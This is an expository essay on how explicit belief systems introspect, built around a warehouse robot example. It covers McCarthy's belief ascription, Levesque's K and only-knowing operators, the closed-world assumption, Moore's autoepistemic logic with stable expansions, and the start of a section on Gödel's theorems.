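# Introspection in explicit belief systems: how precisely a designed system can report its own beliefs

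## What an explicit belief system is, and what it means for it to know its own beliefs

An explicit belief system is a computer system that keeps its beliefs in a form that people and programs can read. It stores them as sentences in a formal language, or as probabilities for such sentences, together with rules for deriving more. Introspection is the system's ability to form beliefs about those beliefs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave much the same definition for machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979): acquiring beliefs about the state of one's own mind. The subject has stayed mostly within knowledge representation, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to write down what a program takes to be true. It borrows heavily from mathematical logic.

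Introspection is useful in practice because a system has to notice a gap in its information before it can do anything about it. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, describes a robot that holds three facts about the positions of a black, a dotted and a white block. A striped block appears in the scene, but the robot's beliefs don't change, and a user tells it to put the striped block on the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but none of its three facts is about that block, so they don't prompt the question. The robot has to look through its beliefs, find nothing about the block, and conclude that it does not know. McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, expected that robots would often find that their memory could not settle a question and would have to look outside it for the answer.

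Planning raises the same need. Davis and Morgenstern's tutorial notes, *Epistemic Logic and its Applications*, give the example of Debby, who wants to read *Moby Dick* and knows that her copy is somewhere on the bookshelf. She plans to look along the shelf and then take the book. A planner can account for the first step only if it can represent that Debby does not yet know where on the shelf the book is.

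### The belief store

A belief store is the inspectable collection of sentences or probabilities that a system holds as its beliefs. Much of the literature calls it a knowledge base, a slightly misleading name because some of its sentences may be false. To draw conclusions from the store, a system needs derivation rules such as modus ponens, which derives "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Bolander illustrates this with a truck driver who reads that vehicles higher than 2 metres cannot pass through a tunnel. A program that has that sentence, the sentence that the truck is 3 metres high, and a little arithmetic can derive a short formal proof that the truck cannot pass. Logicians call a store together with its rules a theory. The stored sentences are its axioms, and whatever the rules can derive from them are its theorems. In 1959, McCarthy proposed a program of this kind that would hold sentences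 in memory, draw inferences from them, and do whatever it concluded would advance its goals.

Many machines have no such store, but people still find it convenient to ascribe beliefs to them. McCarthy's example is the thermostat, to which he ascribes three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. These beliefs are part of an outsider's description of how the thermostat's states track the temperature and control the furnace; the device itself contains no such sentences. McCarthy thought the description legitimate and sometimes useful for finding faults. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither did; the cause was a stuck valve. People had to make this diagnosis themselves. The heating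 system could not report that it was unable to shut off the hot water, and McCarthy explicitly denies that the thermostat has any beliefs about its own beliefs.

### A warehouse robot

A small example will serve from here on. A warehouse robot looks after two parcels, numbered 7 and 8, and two shelves, A and B. Its belief store contains four sentences:

1. Parcel 7 is on shelf A or on shelf B: On(7, A) ∨ On(7, B).
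2. Parcel 8 is on shelf A: On(8, A).
3. Nothing on shelf A is on shelf B: ∀x (On(x, A) → ¬On(x, B)).
4. Everything on shelf A is fragile: ∀x (On(x, A) → Fragile(x)).

The robot doesn't store the sentence Fragile(8), but it can derive it in two steps. Substituting parcel 8 for x in sentence 4 gives On(8, A) → Fragile(8). Sentence 2 states On(8, A), so Fragile(8) follows by modus ponens. In the same way, the robot can derive ¬On(8, B) from sentences 2 and 3.

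The location of parcel 7 is another matter. With the ordinary rules of logic, a sentence is derivable exactly when it is true in every situation that makes all the stored sentences true. There are six basic facts in this little world (whether each parcel is on A, whether it is on B, and whether it is fragile), hence 2⁶ = 64 conceivable combinations. Only three of them fit the store:

| | Parcel 7 | Parcel 8 |
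|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | on A, fragile | on A, fragile |
| Situation 2 | on B, fragile | on A, fragile |
| Situation 3 | on B, not fragile | on A, fragile |

"Parcel 7 is on shelf A" is true in situation 1 and false in the other two, so the robot can derive neither that sentence nor its negation. It can still derive that the parcel is on exactly one of the two shelves, and that if the parcel is not fragile, it is on B. A worker who fetched the parcel and found a sack of gravel, which is not fragile, could therefore conclude that it had been on B.

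### Three meanings of "I believe"

Now someone asks the robot, "Do you believe that parcel 8 is fragile?" This is a self-query, a question about the robot's own beliefs, and it can be read in at least three ways.

Whether the robot believes parcel 8 is fragile depends on which kind of belief is meant. A stored belief is a sentence literally present in the store. The store contains neither Fragile(8) nor its negation, so in this sense the robot has no belief either way. A derivable belief is a sentence that follows from the stored ones, whether or not the system has worked it out. In this sense, the robot does believe parcel 8 is fragile. The belief acted on is what the robot's behaviour shows it to take as true. Suppose the programmers let the gripper set its force from a table of parcel weights and never connected that table to the belief store. Parcel 8 is heavy, so the robot clamps it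 as hard as it clamps a crate of bolts. Judging by its behaviour, the robot takes parcel 8 to be sturdy.

So the same robot at the same moment can truthfully answer "no view", "yes" and "no, the opposite". The answers differ because the question is underspecified, not because the self-report has malfunctioned. A designer has to decide which of the three meanings a self-query has and build the system to answer accordingly.

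Writers on the subject differ on what counts as a system's beliefs. Bolander distinguishes explicit knowledge (the axioms) from implicit knowledge (the other theorems). He works mostly with the implicit kind because he wants to guarantee that an agent can never infer a contradiction, whatever it has inferred so far. Davis and Morgenstern also begin with derivability, but concede that it is hopeless as a description of real thinkers, since it implies that anyone who knew the axioms of a mathematical field would know all its theorems. Haas (1983), in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, builds his theory around this objection. He points out that a mathematics teacher should not assume that students who accept the axiom of choice will infer that every set can be well-ordered, although the second follows from the first. The robot in his theory believes a sentence only if a standard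 retrieval procedure can find it in constant time, so a sentence it would need ten minutes to work out does not count as a belief.

Haas draws the line slightly more broadly than the definition of stored beliefs used here, because he allows a retrieval procedure that looks inside compound sentences. If the store contains "p and q" as a single entry, such a procedure can return p. The line between stored and derivable beliefs also moves over time if a system adds each newly proved theorem to its axioms, as Bolander suggests. If a warehouse robot built that way derived Fragile(8) on Monday, it would store that sentence and give a different answer about its stored beliefs on Tuesday, even if no parcel had moved.

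The belief acted on is the hardest of the three to identify, because behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs. A robot that clamps parcel 8 at full force may believe it is sturdy, or may believe it is fragile but have no goal of keeping it intact. McCarthy therefore judges an ascription of beliefs as a whole. A good ascription explains the machine's behaviour as doing what it believes will achieve its goals, keeps its beliefs reasonably consistent, and assumes no more beliefs than the behaviour requires. For a program that stores sentences and reasons from them, he hoped this test would pick out the stored sentences, and admitted he would be somewhat embarrassed if an entirely different set passed it as well or better. The gripper shows how that could happen, but how often it happens in working systems is a question for experiment.

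### Positive and negative introspection

Write Bel(p) for "the system believes p". Logicians describe ideal self-knowledge with two principles:

- Positive introspection: if the system believes p, it believes that it believes p. In symbols, Bel(p) → Bel(Bel(p)).
- Negative introspection: if the system does not believe p, it believes that it does not believe p. In symbols, ¬Bel(p) → Bel(¬Bel(p)).

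If the warehouse robot believes whatever it can derive, positive introspection requires it to believe that it believes parcel 8 is fragile. Negative introspection requires it to believe that it doesn't believe parcel 7 is on A, and that it doesn't believe parcel 7 is off A. Together, those last two beliefs would lead it to look or ask.

Neither principle can be a rule about what the store literally contains. If storing p required storing Bel(p), then storing Bel(p) would require storing Bel(Bel(p)), and so on without end, and no finite memory could hold the result. Haas gives the example of John, who believes that snow is white. John may well believe that he believes it, but the 500th sentence in the series would be impossible to read, let alone believe. Haas instead has the system introspect when a question requires it. His robot does this by searching its memory and noting whether the search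 returned anything.

The two principles also differ in difficulty. One derivation of p is enough to establish that the robot believes p, but establishing that it does not believe p requires ruling out every possible derivation. Davis and Morgenstern explain that this is always possible in principle in propositional logic, where sentences combine basic facts with "and", "or", "not" and "if". In richer logics, a system may be unable to derive p and also unable to show that it never will.

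Satisfying both principles on paper proves little. Davis and Morgenstern also consider a definition of knowledge for simple devices: a device knows p if p is true whenever the device is in its present state. A mercury thermometer that points to 20 degrees then knows that the room is at 20 degrees. It also knows that any exposed ice in the room is melting, and that four colours suffice for any planar map, since that is true whatever the mercury does. The thermometer's introspection is perfect by this definition too. If it knows p in its present state, then "the thermometer knows p" is true whenever it is in that state, so it knows that it knows p. The same reasoning covers what it does not know. The thermometer is very similar to McCarthy's thermostat, which had no introspective beliefs, and it has all of them only because of how knowledge is defined here. Neither device can answer questions.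 What matters for an explicit belief system is therefore whether it can answer correctly when asked about its beliefs, and the two principles describe what the answers should be.

### Right about itself, wrong about the world

Suppose a night worker has moved parcel 8 to shelf B and told nobody. Sentence 2 is now false. If asked whether it believes that parcel 8 is on shelf A, the robot answers yes. This self-report is accurate because the robot does hold that belief, even though the belief is false. Improving the robot's self-reports would not correct the belief.

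Inspecting the store would not reveal the mistake. Davis and Morgenstern note that to tell whether the sentences in a knowledge base are true, one has to know what the symbols stand for and then check the world. Self-queries should therefore be about belief. Knowledge implies truth, so "Do you *know* that parcel 8 is on A?" is partly a question about the shelf. Davis and Morgenstern give the example of a person firmly convinced that the world is flat. He does not know that it is flat, because it isn't, and he is in no position to notice that he does not know it. Negative introspection therefore fails for his knowledge, even if it holds perfectly for his beliefs.

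The robot can also make the opposite error. With parcel 8 back in its place, the robot's derivable belief that the parcel is fragile is true. But if the robot checks only its stored sentences and reports that nothing it believes implies that the parcel is fragile, it is wrong about its own beliefs.

Probabilities make the two kinds of accuracy easier to confuse, because a number looks like a measurement. If the robot's store gives "parcel 7 is on shelf A" a probability of 0.8 and the robot reports 0.8, it has reported its belief exactly. Whether 0.8 is a good probability to hold is a question of calibration, which can be checked only against a record of outcomes. If the robot is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the sentences to which it gives 0.8 will turn out true. If workers checked a hundred of them and found only 55 true, the robot would be badly overconfident, even though all hundred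 reports of its beliefs were exact.

### What a perfect self-report would be

McCarthy (2004) argued in *Notes on Self-Awareness* that designers can usefully give programs much greater self-awareness than humans have, because a program can have access to every component of its own memory and state. This access is nearly all a program needs to report its stored beliefs. But a list of stored sentences doesn't include everything that follows from them, or any table that controls the gripper instead.

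A standard for comparison is useful here. Fix one of the three meanings of belief, and let the system face self-queries about any sentence p in its language. Its self-report is perfect if it meets four conditions:

- Every yes is right: when it answers yes, it does believe p in the chosen sense.
- Every no is right: when it answers no, it does not believe p in that sense.
- It always gives an answer.
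- The answer comes in usable time, which for a robot waiting in an aisle means seconds.

A "no" here means "I do not believe p", which is weaker than "I believe that p is false". The robot should answer no to both "Do you believe parcel 7 is on shelf A?" and "Do you believe parcel 7 is not on shelf A?"

A simple design can meet some of these conditions while failing others. A robot that replies "I cannot tell" to every question never makes a false report, but it is useless. A robot that only looks for p among its stored sentences, saying yes if it finds p and no otherwise, always answers, and does so quickly. If the question concerns derivable belief, its yes answers are all correct, but it wrongly denies believing that parcel 8 is fragile, which it can derive but has not stored.

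The warehouse robot can meet all four conditions for derivable belief when there are two parcels, two shelves and questions only about where the parcels are and whether they are fragile. It checks all 64 combinations, keeps the three that are consistent with its stored beliefs, and answers yes if p is true in all three and no otherwise. With twenty parcels, it would have to check 2⁶⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion.

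## How a belief store answers questions about what it believes and does not believe

The warehouse robot can answer "Do you believe that parcel 8 is fragile?" by checking the three situations that fit its store. Workers will also ask questions about both what is on the shelves and what the robot believes about it, such as "Is parcel 7 on a shelf where you don't know it to be?" A yes means that the parcel is in the racks but somebody will have to look for it. Ordinary logic cannot express this question directly. Without the words about knowledge, it becomes "Is parcel 7 on a shelf where it is not?", which is a contradiction.

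Hector Levesque (1981) argued in *The Interaction with Incomplete Knowledge Bases* that people who query an incomplete store need a language that can refer to both the application domain and the state of the store. His language has an extra symbol, K, usually read as "it is known that". In *Reasoning about (Lack of) Knowledge*, a set of lecture slides on Levesque's logic, Schwering argues that it would not scale to invent a new basic sentence, instead of using K, for each thing a robot might know, such as "the robot knows that 7 is on A" or "the robot knows that 7 is on A or B".

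### Asking with K

Kp is true when p is true in every situation that fits the store, that is, when the robot can derive p. So K is the same as Bel, where belief means derivable belief. K does not require p to be true, although it is usually read as "knows". If the night worker moves parcel 8 to shelf B and tells nobody, K On(8, A) still holds. As a belief operator, K attaches to one sentence at a time, so expressing "some of my beliefs are false" needs a different kind of language.

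Here are three questions about parcel 7, with s standing for a shelf:

| Question | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is parcel 7 on some shelf? | ∃s On(7, s) | yes |
| Is there a shelf you know it is on? | ∃s K On(7, s) | no |
| Is it on a shelf you do not know it to be on? | ∃s (On(7, s) ∧ ¬K On(7, s)) | yes |

Levesque gives a similar example. Suppose a store contains only the sentence that Mary or Susan is a student. Then there is a student, but nobody whom the system knows to be a student. So there is a student whom the system does not know to be one.

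The position of K changes what a formula means. K∃s On(7, s) means that the robot knows parcel 7 is on some shelf, while ∃s K On(7, s) means that the robot knows which shelf it is on. The second formula implies the first, but not the other way round. In Schwering's everyday example, you know that Jane has a phone number but not what it is, so you look it up.

Knowing which shelf a parcel is on requires more than a description of the shelf. Schwering notes that if someone asks who Sally's father is, "John's boss" is not a good answer. The language therefore has standard names, which refer to the same individual in every situation. "A" and "B" are standard names for the robot's shelves. "The shelf that parcel 7 is on" is not a standard name, because it refers to A in situation 1 and B in the other two. If such descriptions counted as answers, the robot could claim to know where every parcel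 is, because each parcel is on the shelf that it is on.

### Getting rid of K

A theorem prover for ordinary logic has no rules for K, the operator for "the store believes that", so Levesque's method removes every K from the query. It works from the innermost K outward. For each K, it finds the individuals for which the store entails the formula after the K, then replaces the K and its formula with a description of those individuals, the known instances. When no K is left, one ordinary entailment test settles the query.

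The question "Is parcel 7 on a shelf you do not know it to be on?" is written ∃s (On(7, s) ∧ ¬K On(7, s)). The formula contains one K, in front of On(7, s).

1. Put A in place of s. The store does not entail On(7, A), because parcel 7 is on B in situations 2 and 3.
2. Put B in place of s. The store does not entail On(7, B), because parcel 7 is on A in situation 1.
3. Put in the name of a shelf that the store never mentions, say C. The store does not entail On(7, C) either.
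4. So On(7, s) has no known instances, and K On(7, s) becomes FALSE, a sentence that is false in every situation.
5. The query is now ∃s (On(7, s) ∧ ¬FALSE), which simplifies to ∃s On(7, s). Sentence 1 of the store entails this, so the answer is yes.

The same three tests answer "Is there a shelf you know it is on?" That query becomes ∃s FALSE, and the robot answers no.

Testing the imaginary shelf C allows a finite number of tests to cover an unlimited number of objects. The store contains nothing that distinguishes C from D or E, so whatever it entails about one it entails about all. Suppose a worker asks for which parcels x the robot knows that x is fragile if it is on shelf A. The robot tests parcels 7 and 8 and a parcel 9 that the store doesn't mention. Sentence 4 gives a yes for all three, so the description is "every x". If the worker asks instead which parcels the robot knows to be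 on shelf A, only parcel 8 passes, so the description is "x = 8".

Under this treatment of names, Levesque's logic assumes an infinite supply of individuals, so a store containing "everything that exists is A, B or C" contradicts the logic. Schwering avoids this by limiting a predicate instead of the universe. The designer writes "every *shelf* is A or B" and leaves the total number of things open.

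The reduction also lets the robot introspect. The question "Do you know that you do not know that parcel 7 is on A?" is written K¬K On(7, A). The reduction replaces the inner K On(7, A) with FALSE, which leaves K¬FALSE. Since ¬FALSE is true in every situation, the answer is yes. Positive and negative introspection are both theorems of this logic because whether Kp holds depends on the whole set of situations that fit the store, and that set is the same whichever of them is the real one. The robot therefore satisfies both principles without storing any sentences about its own beliefs.

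If every basic fact in a query stands inside some K, the answer is always yes or no. The reduction replaces all those facts with TRUE, FALSE or statements about which name is which, leaving no facts about the warehouse in doubt. A mixed question, with some basic facts inside a K and some outside, can leave the robot unsure. For example, "Is every fragile parcel one that you know to be on shelf A?" reduces to "Is parcel 8 the only fragile parcel?" That is true in situation 3 and false in situations 1 and 2, so the robot should reply that it does not know. It fully knows its own beliefs but lacks information about parcel 7.

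Mehdi, Rudolph and Grimm, in *Epistemic Querying of OWL Knowledge Bases*, applied the same idea to OWL, the standard language for knowledge bases on the web. Their program, EQuIKa, replaces each K-part of a query with a list of its known instances and passes the resulting query to an unmodified OWL reasoner. In their example, a store records that Mountadam Riesling is a white wine from an Australian region. A query for white wines that are not from a French region returns nothing, because the store does not rule out that the Riesling is also from one, but a query for known white wines that are *not known* to be from a French region returns the Riesling. EQuIKa makes at most as many calls to the reasoner as there are Ks in the query, and the first experiments suggested that the method was practical. They had to leave out stores that list everything there is, for the reason given above.

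### Questions to databases are questions about belief

Mehdi and colleagues also report the logician Raymond Reiter's argument that ordinary first-order logic is inadequate as a query language for databases. The case for K is clearest with integrity constraints, the rules that a database's contents must satisfy. Evangelista (2004), in *A Knowledge-Level View of Consistent Query Answers*, follows Reiter in treating a constraint as a statement about what the database knows, whereas the usual view treats it as a statement about the world.

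Suppose the manager requires every parcel to have a location. If this is a constraint on the warehouse, it means "every parcel is on some shelf". Parcel 7 satisfies that by sentence 1, so the robot's store gives no warning. But the manager presumably wanted the robot to be able to find every parcel. That constraint is "for every parcel, there is a shelf that the robot knows it is on", and parcel 7 violates it. Mehdi and colleagues make the same point with wine. A store can contain the sentence that every wine is dry, off-dry or sweet without recording how sweet any particular wine is. A constraint that uses K detects the missing information.

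K-queries can give useful answers even when the store contradicts itself, if the designer chooses the situations carefully. In Evangelista's example, one office of a company records Jane Smith's social security number as 123, another records it as 456, and a company rule says that an employee has only one number. No situation fits both records and the rule. Under the plain definition of K, the system knows whatever is true in every situation that fits, so when none fits, it would report that it knows the number is 123 and also knows that it is not. Evangelista instead treats each way of repairing the database as a possible situation. The system then answers yes to "Does Jane have a number?" and no to "Do you know it?", and the other employees' records stay usable.

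### Why failing to derive p can mean not believing it

The robot's four sentences are about parcels and shelves, and none of them implies "the robot does not believe that parcel 7 is on shelf A". The robot concludes this when it finishes searching for a derivation of "parcel 7 is on shelf A" and finds none. This inference assumes that the store contains everything the robot believes.

In an example from the lecture *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing*, a woman knows only that George's father is a teacher. She therefore knows that someone is a teacher, but she does not know who. Without the assumption that this is *all* she knows, her ignorance would not follow, because she might also know that George's father is Frank.

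Levesque (1987), in *All I Know*, presented a logic that can express this "all". He later wrote it as a second operator, O, for "only knowing". Let e be the set of situations that the robot considers possible. Then:

- Kp holds if every situation in e makes p true.
- Op holds if every situation in e makes p true *and* every situation that makes p true is in e.

K sets a lower limit on what the robot believes, and O sets both a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the robot also believed, from some other source, that parcel 7 is on B. Situation 1 would drop out of e, leaving situations 2 and 3. All four stored sentences would still be true in both, so K would still hold for the store. But O would fail, because situation 1 fits the four sentences and is not in e.

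When the stored sentences are not about belief, there is exactly one set e for which O holds, so every question about what the robot believes has a definite answer. This is why the robot is entitled to say "I do not believe it", and why Schwering states the reduction as a theorem about what follows from *only* knowing the store.

Inspecting the store cannot confirm that it is complete in this sense, because completeness depends on how the robot was built. Suppose the navigation software keeps its own map, which places parcel 7 on shelf B. The robot searches its store, finds nothing, and reports that it does not believe the parcel is on B. Although the report describes the store correctly, it is arguably wrong about the robot as a whole. A careful designer would either feed the map into the store or have the robot make a weaker claim, such as "My inventory does not settle which shelf parcel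 7 is on."

### Not believing, and believing not

"I do not believe that p" is written ¬Kp, and "I believe that p is false" is written K¬p. The robot can assert both when p is On(8, B), but only ¬Kp when p is On(7, B).

A rule that confuses not believing that a parcel is fragile with believing that it is not fragile could break something. Suppose the warehouse has a conveyor belt that is safe only for sturdy goods, and a programmer lets the robot put a parcel on the belt whenever it does not believe that the parcel is fragile. The robot does not believe that parcel 7 is fragile, because the parcel may be the sack of gravel from situation 3, so it loads the parcel. But in situations 1 and 2 the parcel is fragile, and the belt could break it. The rule should let the robot use the belt only when it believes that the parcel is *not* fragile. The robot's self-knowledge is the same under either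 rule, so the mistake is in which belief the programmer told it to check.

Some systems have a separate query for what their beliefs do not rule out. Vezina and Esfandiari (2022), in *Epistemic Reasoning in Jason*, added one to Jason, a programming language for software agents with explicit beliefs. Their "possible(p)" means ¬K¬p, that is, the agent does not know p to be false. In their example, an agent has a map of a small grid but does not know which cell it is in. It perceives an obstacle directly below it, which leaves two possible cells. The shortest path to its goal starts with a step left from one cell and right from the other, so the agent can at least rule out stepping up or down. The program keeps a list of possible situations and removes those that conflict with each new belief. When the agent withdraws a belief, some removed situations may become possible again, so the program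 applies the current beliefs to the original list.

In other stores, a missing fact is meant to be taken as false. Brachman and Levesque (2005) describe an airline guide that lists direct flights from Cleveland to Toronto and from Toronto to North Bay and Winnipeg. It does not state that there is no direct flight from Cleveland to North Bay. Someone relying on entailment alone would have to answer "I don't know" when asked if there is one, but travellers don't read a flight guide that way. Reiter observed that negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so people list only the positive ones and leave the reader to infer the rest. His closed-world assumption formalizes this habit by adding ¬p for every basic sentence p that the store does not entail.

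The closed-world assumption changes the system's beliefs, whereas a K-query only reports them. It can also make a store that contains an "or" inconsistent. The robot's store entails neither On(7, A) nor On(7, B), so under the assumption the robot would add the negation of each. Together, the two negations contradict sentence 1, which places the parcel on one shelf or the other.

A designer should apply the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not recorded as false, only to parts of the store where someone can vouch that the list of positive facts is complete. The list of today's deliveries is a good candidate, but the location of parcels isn't. The wording of the answer should also show whether the system used the assumption. "No, parcel 12 did not arrive today; the delivery list is complete" is a claim about the world, and it would be false if the parcel arrived but the driver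 forgot to log it. "I have no record that parcel 12 arrived" would still be true in that case.

### When the store talks about its own beliefs

So far, K has appeared only in questions. The store might also hold sentences about belief, since people often reason from them. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) gives the example of a music lover who believes that if a concert takes place, she knows about it. She knows of no concert tonight, so she concludes that there isn't one. Her belief about concerts is a closed-world assumption limited to that subject, and it is written into the store as an ordinary belief.

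Robert Moore developed autoepistemic logic, the standard logic for such reasoning. His paper *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (1985) presents it as a model of an ideally rational agent that reflects on its own beliefs. The logic adds an operator L to propositional logic, where Lp means "I believe p". The music lover's rule is concert → L concert.

Adding a belief to the store can remove conclusions drawn this way. If the music lover learns of tonight's concert from a poster, she stops believing that there is no concert. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, unlike ordinary logic, where adding an axiom never removes a theorem.

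Moore's project report *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985) uses an old philosophical puzzle to show why a system's own beliefs need special treatment. "P is true, but he doesn't believe P" is a normal sentence, while "P is true, but I don't believe P" is very odd. The odd sentence can easily be true, since there are many truths I don't believe. But I can't coherently believe it, because believing the first half makes the second half false.

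Moore therefore needed to define which sets of beliefs a rational agent could hold on the basis of a given store. Accurate introspection is not enough to make a set rational. Konolige (1992) considers a store containing only "p or q", and a set of beliefs that contains p, "I believe p", "I believe p or q" and so on. Every statement in the set about the agent's beliefs is correct, but nothing in the store supports p. Similarly, a robot in the warehouse could believe for no reason that parcel 7 is on shelf A and still report that belief accurately.

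Moore's answer was the stable expansion, a full set of beliefs that agrees with the store and with what the set itself says is believed and not believed. Gelfond (1987), in *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories*, writes it as an equation. A set E is a stable expansion of a store T if

E = Cn(T ∪ {Lp : p is in E} ∪ {¬Lp : p is not in E}).

Cn stands for everything that follows by propositional logic, treating each sentence beginning with L as one unanalysed unit. E is a stable expansion if it is exactly the set of sentences that follow from the store together with "I believe p" for every p in E and "I do not believe p" for every p outside E.

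Because E stands on both sides of the equation, the system has to guess and check; it cannot reason forward from the store until it runs out of conclusions. *Autoepistemic logic (AEL)* (2002), another set of lecture slides, gives the procedure. The system lists the sentences that appear directly after an L in the store. For each way of dividing them into believed and not believed, it adds the matching L-sentences to the store and draws the consequences. The guess is correct if every sentence guessed to be believed now follows and no sentence guessed to be unbelieved does.

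### Three stores with one sentence each

Let p be "parcel 8 is on hold" and q be "parcel 8 may ship". Consider three robots, each with a single sentence in its store. In each sentence, L applies only to p, so there are just two guesses to check.

| Store | Guess | Result | Does the guess come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬Lp → q | p believed: add Lp | p does not follow | no |
| ¬Lp → q | p not believed: add ¬Lp | q follows, p does not | yes |
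| Lp → p | p believed: add Lp | p follows | yes |
| Lp → p | p not believed: add ¬Lp | p does not follow | yes |
| ¬Lp → p | p believed: add Lp | p does not follow | no |
| ¬Lp → p | p not believed: add ¬Lp | p follows | no |

The store with ¬Lp → q ("if I do not believe that parcel 8 is on hold, it may ship") has one stable expansion. In it, the robot believes that the parcel may ship, believes that it believes this, and believes that it does not believe there is a hold. If a clerk adds p, the only stable expansion contains p but not q.

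The store with Lp → p ("if I believe that parcel 8 is on hold, it is on hold") has two expansions. In one, the robot has no belief about whether parcel 8 is on hold. In the other, it believes that the parcel is on hold, and its only reason is that belief itself.

A store containing only ¬Lp → p ("if I do not believe that parcel 8 is on hold, it is on hold") has no stable expansion. If the robot does not believe that the parcel is on hold, it can derive that it is, and so should believe it. If the robot does believe it, the rule no longer applies, and nothing else in the store supports the belief.

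When asked "Do you believe that parcel 8 is on hold?", the robot with ¬Lp → q should answer no. For the robot with Lp → p, either yes or no would be consistent with everything in its store, while for the robot with ¬Lp → p, neither would be. All three robots can read every sentence they have, and the calculations are short. Even so, a store with only one "if" and one "I believe" can fail to determine what its robot believes, without any arithmetic or a sentence that refers to itself.

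The problem arises when sentences in the store contain L. Gelfond cites a theorem by Wiktor Marek that any consistent store without L has exactly one stable expansion, which matches the single set e that only-knowing gives for such a store. The warehouse robot's four original sentences therefore have exactly one stable expansion.

### What a designer can do

When there is only one expansion, the robot answers from it and the designer has little to do. But the robot should mark conclusions such as "parcel 8 may ship" as depending on the absence of a belief, since a clerk's next entry could remove them.

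The Lp → p store has two expansions, one containing Lp and the other ¬Lp. A cautious policy is to count something as a belief only if both contain it. A robot that followed this policy would have no belief about whether it believes there is a hold, so it would fail at the introspection the logic was supposed to describe. The robot can still use the policy to answer questions if it says that its store leaves the matter unsettled.

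A better remedy for this store is to forbid beliefs that support themselves. Moore's equation lets the robot assume both what it believes and what it does not believe. Konolige allows only assumptions of the form "I do not believe p", so the robot must derive p from the store and those assumptions before it can conclude "I believe p". The robot can't derive the hold without first assuming that it believes in the hold, so only the expansion without the hold remains. This seems to me the right default for self-reports, because someone who hears "I believe that parcel 8 is on hold" will think the robot has some evidence.

 

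Forbidding self-support does not help when two expansions each depend on the absence of the other's beliefs. Gelfond's example is the pair ¬Lp → q and ¬Lq → p. One expansion contains q because it lacks p, and the other contains p because it lacks q. The warehouse robot would have this problem if a programmer gave it the music lover's rule for shelves: "if parcel 7 is on A, I believe it is on A", and the same for B. Suppose the robot does not believe that the parcel is on B. By the rule for B, the parcel is not there, so by sentence 1 it must be on A. The same reasoning with the shelves exchanged puts it on B. The robot therefore has two rival sets of beliefs, each placing the parcel on a definite shelf although nobody has checked. This is the same mistake as applying the closed-world assumption to parcel locations, and removing the two rules fixes it.

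Gelfond's proposal prevents such conflicts in advance. The designer arranges the store in layers, and a rule may mention belief in a sentence only if lower layers have fully settled that sentence. Gelfond calls such a store stratified, and he proves that a consistent stratified store has exactly one stable expansion. For the conveyor belt, it could look like this:

- Layer 0: the four sentences about parcels and shelves.
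- Layer 1: if I believe that parcel 7 is not fragile, it may go on the belt.
- Layer 2: if I do not believe that parcel 7 may go on the belt, I should call a worker.

The robot works through the layers from the bottom up and never has to guess. Layer 0 does not entail "parcel 7 is not fragile", so the rule in layer 1 yields nothing, and from layer 2 the robot concludes that it should call a worker. If the worker opens the parcel, finds gravel and enters "parcel 7 is not fragile" in layer 0, the robot runs through the layers again and concludes that the parcel may go on the belt. It no longer concludes that it should call a worker.

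Neither Lp → p nor ¬Lp → p fits into layers, because each makes p depend on belief in p itself. A program can check for this when somebody adds a rule, before anyone asks the robot a question. Gelfond compares the restriction to a programmer sticking to standard data structures such as stacks and trees. He also shows that the ordinary proof procedure of Prolog, a logic programming language, can answer queries for a broad class of these stores. When a Prolog program concludes "not p" because it failed to prove p, one can read that step as "I do not believe p". Layering excludes some harmless stores along with the bad ones, and Gelfond thought the approach needed quantifiers to be really practical.

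A store with no expansion contains an error, and the robot should report it as one. The rule ¬Lp → p may well have started as a sensible precaution to treat the parcel as on hold when in doubt. But the programmer made the hold depend on the robot not believing that the parcel is on hold, when the doubt was presumably about something else, such as whether customs had cleared it. The rule "If I do not believe that customs has cleared parcel 8, it is on hold" has the same form as ¬Lp → q and gives one expansion. Until somebody rewrites the faulty rule, the robot can answer from the remaining sentences and name the rule it has left out.

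Konolige describes a different repair. An agent believes that the office copier is broken. It also believes that if it does not believe the repairman has arrived, the copier is working. It can therefore derive "I believe that the repairman has arrived", but not that he has arrived, so there is no expansion. Konolige adds the sentence "if I believe that the repairman has arrived, he has arrived", which expresses the agent's confidence in its own beliefs. This produces an expansion in which the repairman has arrived. However, the agent has inferred his arrival from a broken copier and a rule about its own beliefs, though nobody has seen him. A designer would do better to ask whether that rule was true in the first place.

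## What Gödel's theorems rule out, and what they leave open

A system can contain a complete description of its own program, and whenever it can derive a sentence, it can also derive that it can derive it. But a system that meets the conditions of the theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 cannot prove of any sentence, even "0 = 1", that it does not believe it. The online notes *Gödel's Theorem* (2025) call the theorem a "much-abused result", and the popular claim that it shows no system can fully know itself is about half right.

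The warehouse robot could easily report that it did not believe "parcel 7 is on shelf A". A program reached this conclusion by searching the robot's store of beliefs from outside, and the store contained no arithmetic. Gödel's theorems concern a system that must reach such conclusions by its own derivation rules, from a store that contains arithmetic.

### The conditions

The theorems apply to a system that meets five conditions:

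- Its beliefs are the theorems of a single theory, so "belief" means derivable belief.
- A program can check whether any given sentence is an axiom and whether any given sequence of sentences is a correct derivation.
- The theory is consistent.
- The theory contains basic arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication.
- The theory refers to its own theorems through a standard provability formula, which spells out "there is a derivation of this sentence" in the obvious way.

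The two theorems require different amounts of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication suffice for the first, while the standard proofs of the second also need some mathematical induction. Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the whole numbers, includes both the axioms and induction. A theory about something else, such as sets, also meets these requirements if one can translate the arithmetic into it.

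Consistency is on the list because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, including every sentence about the robot itself.

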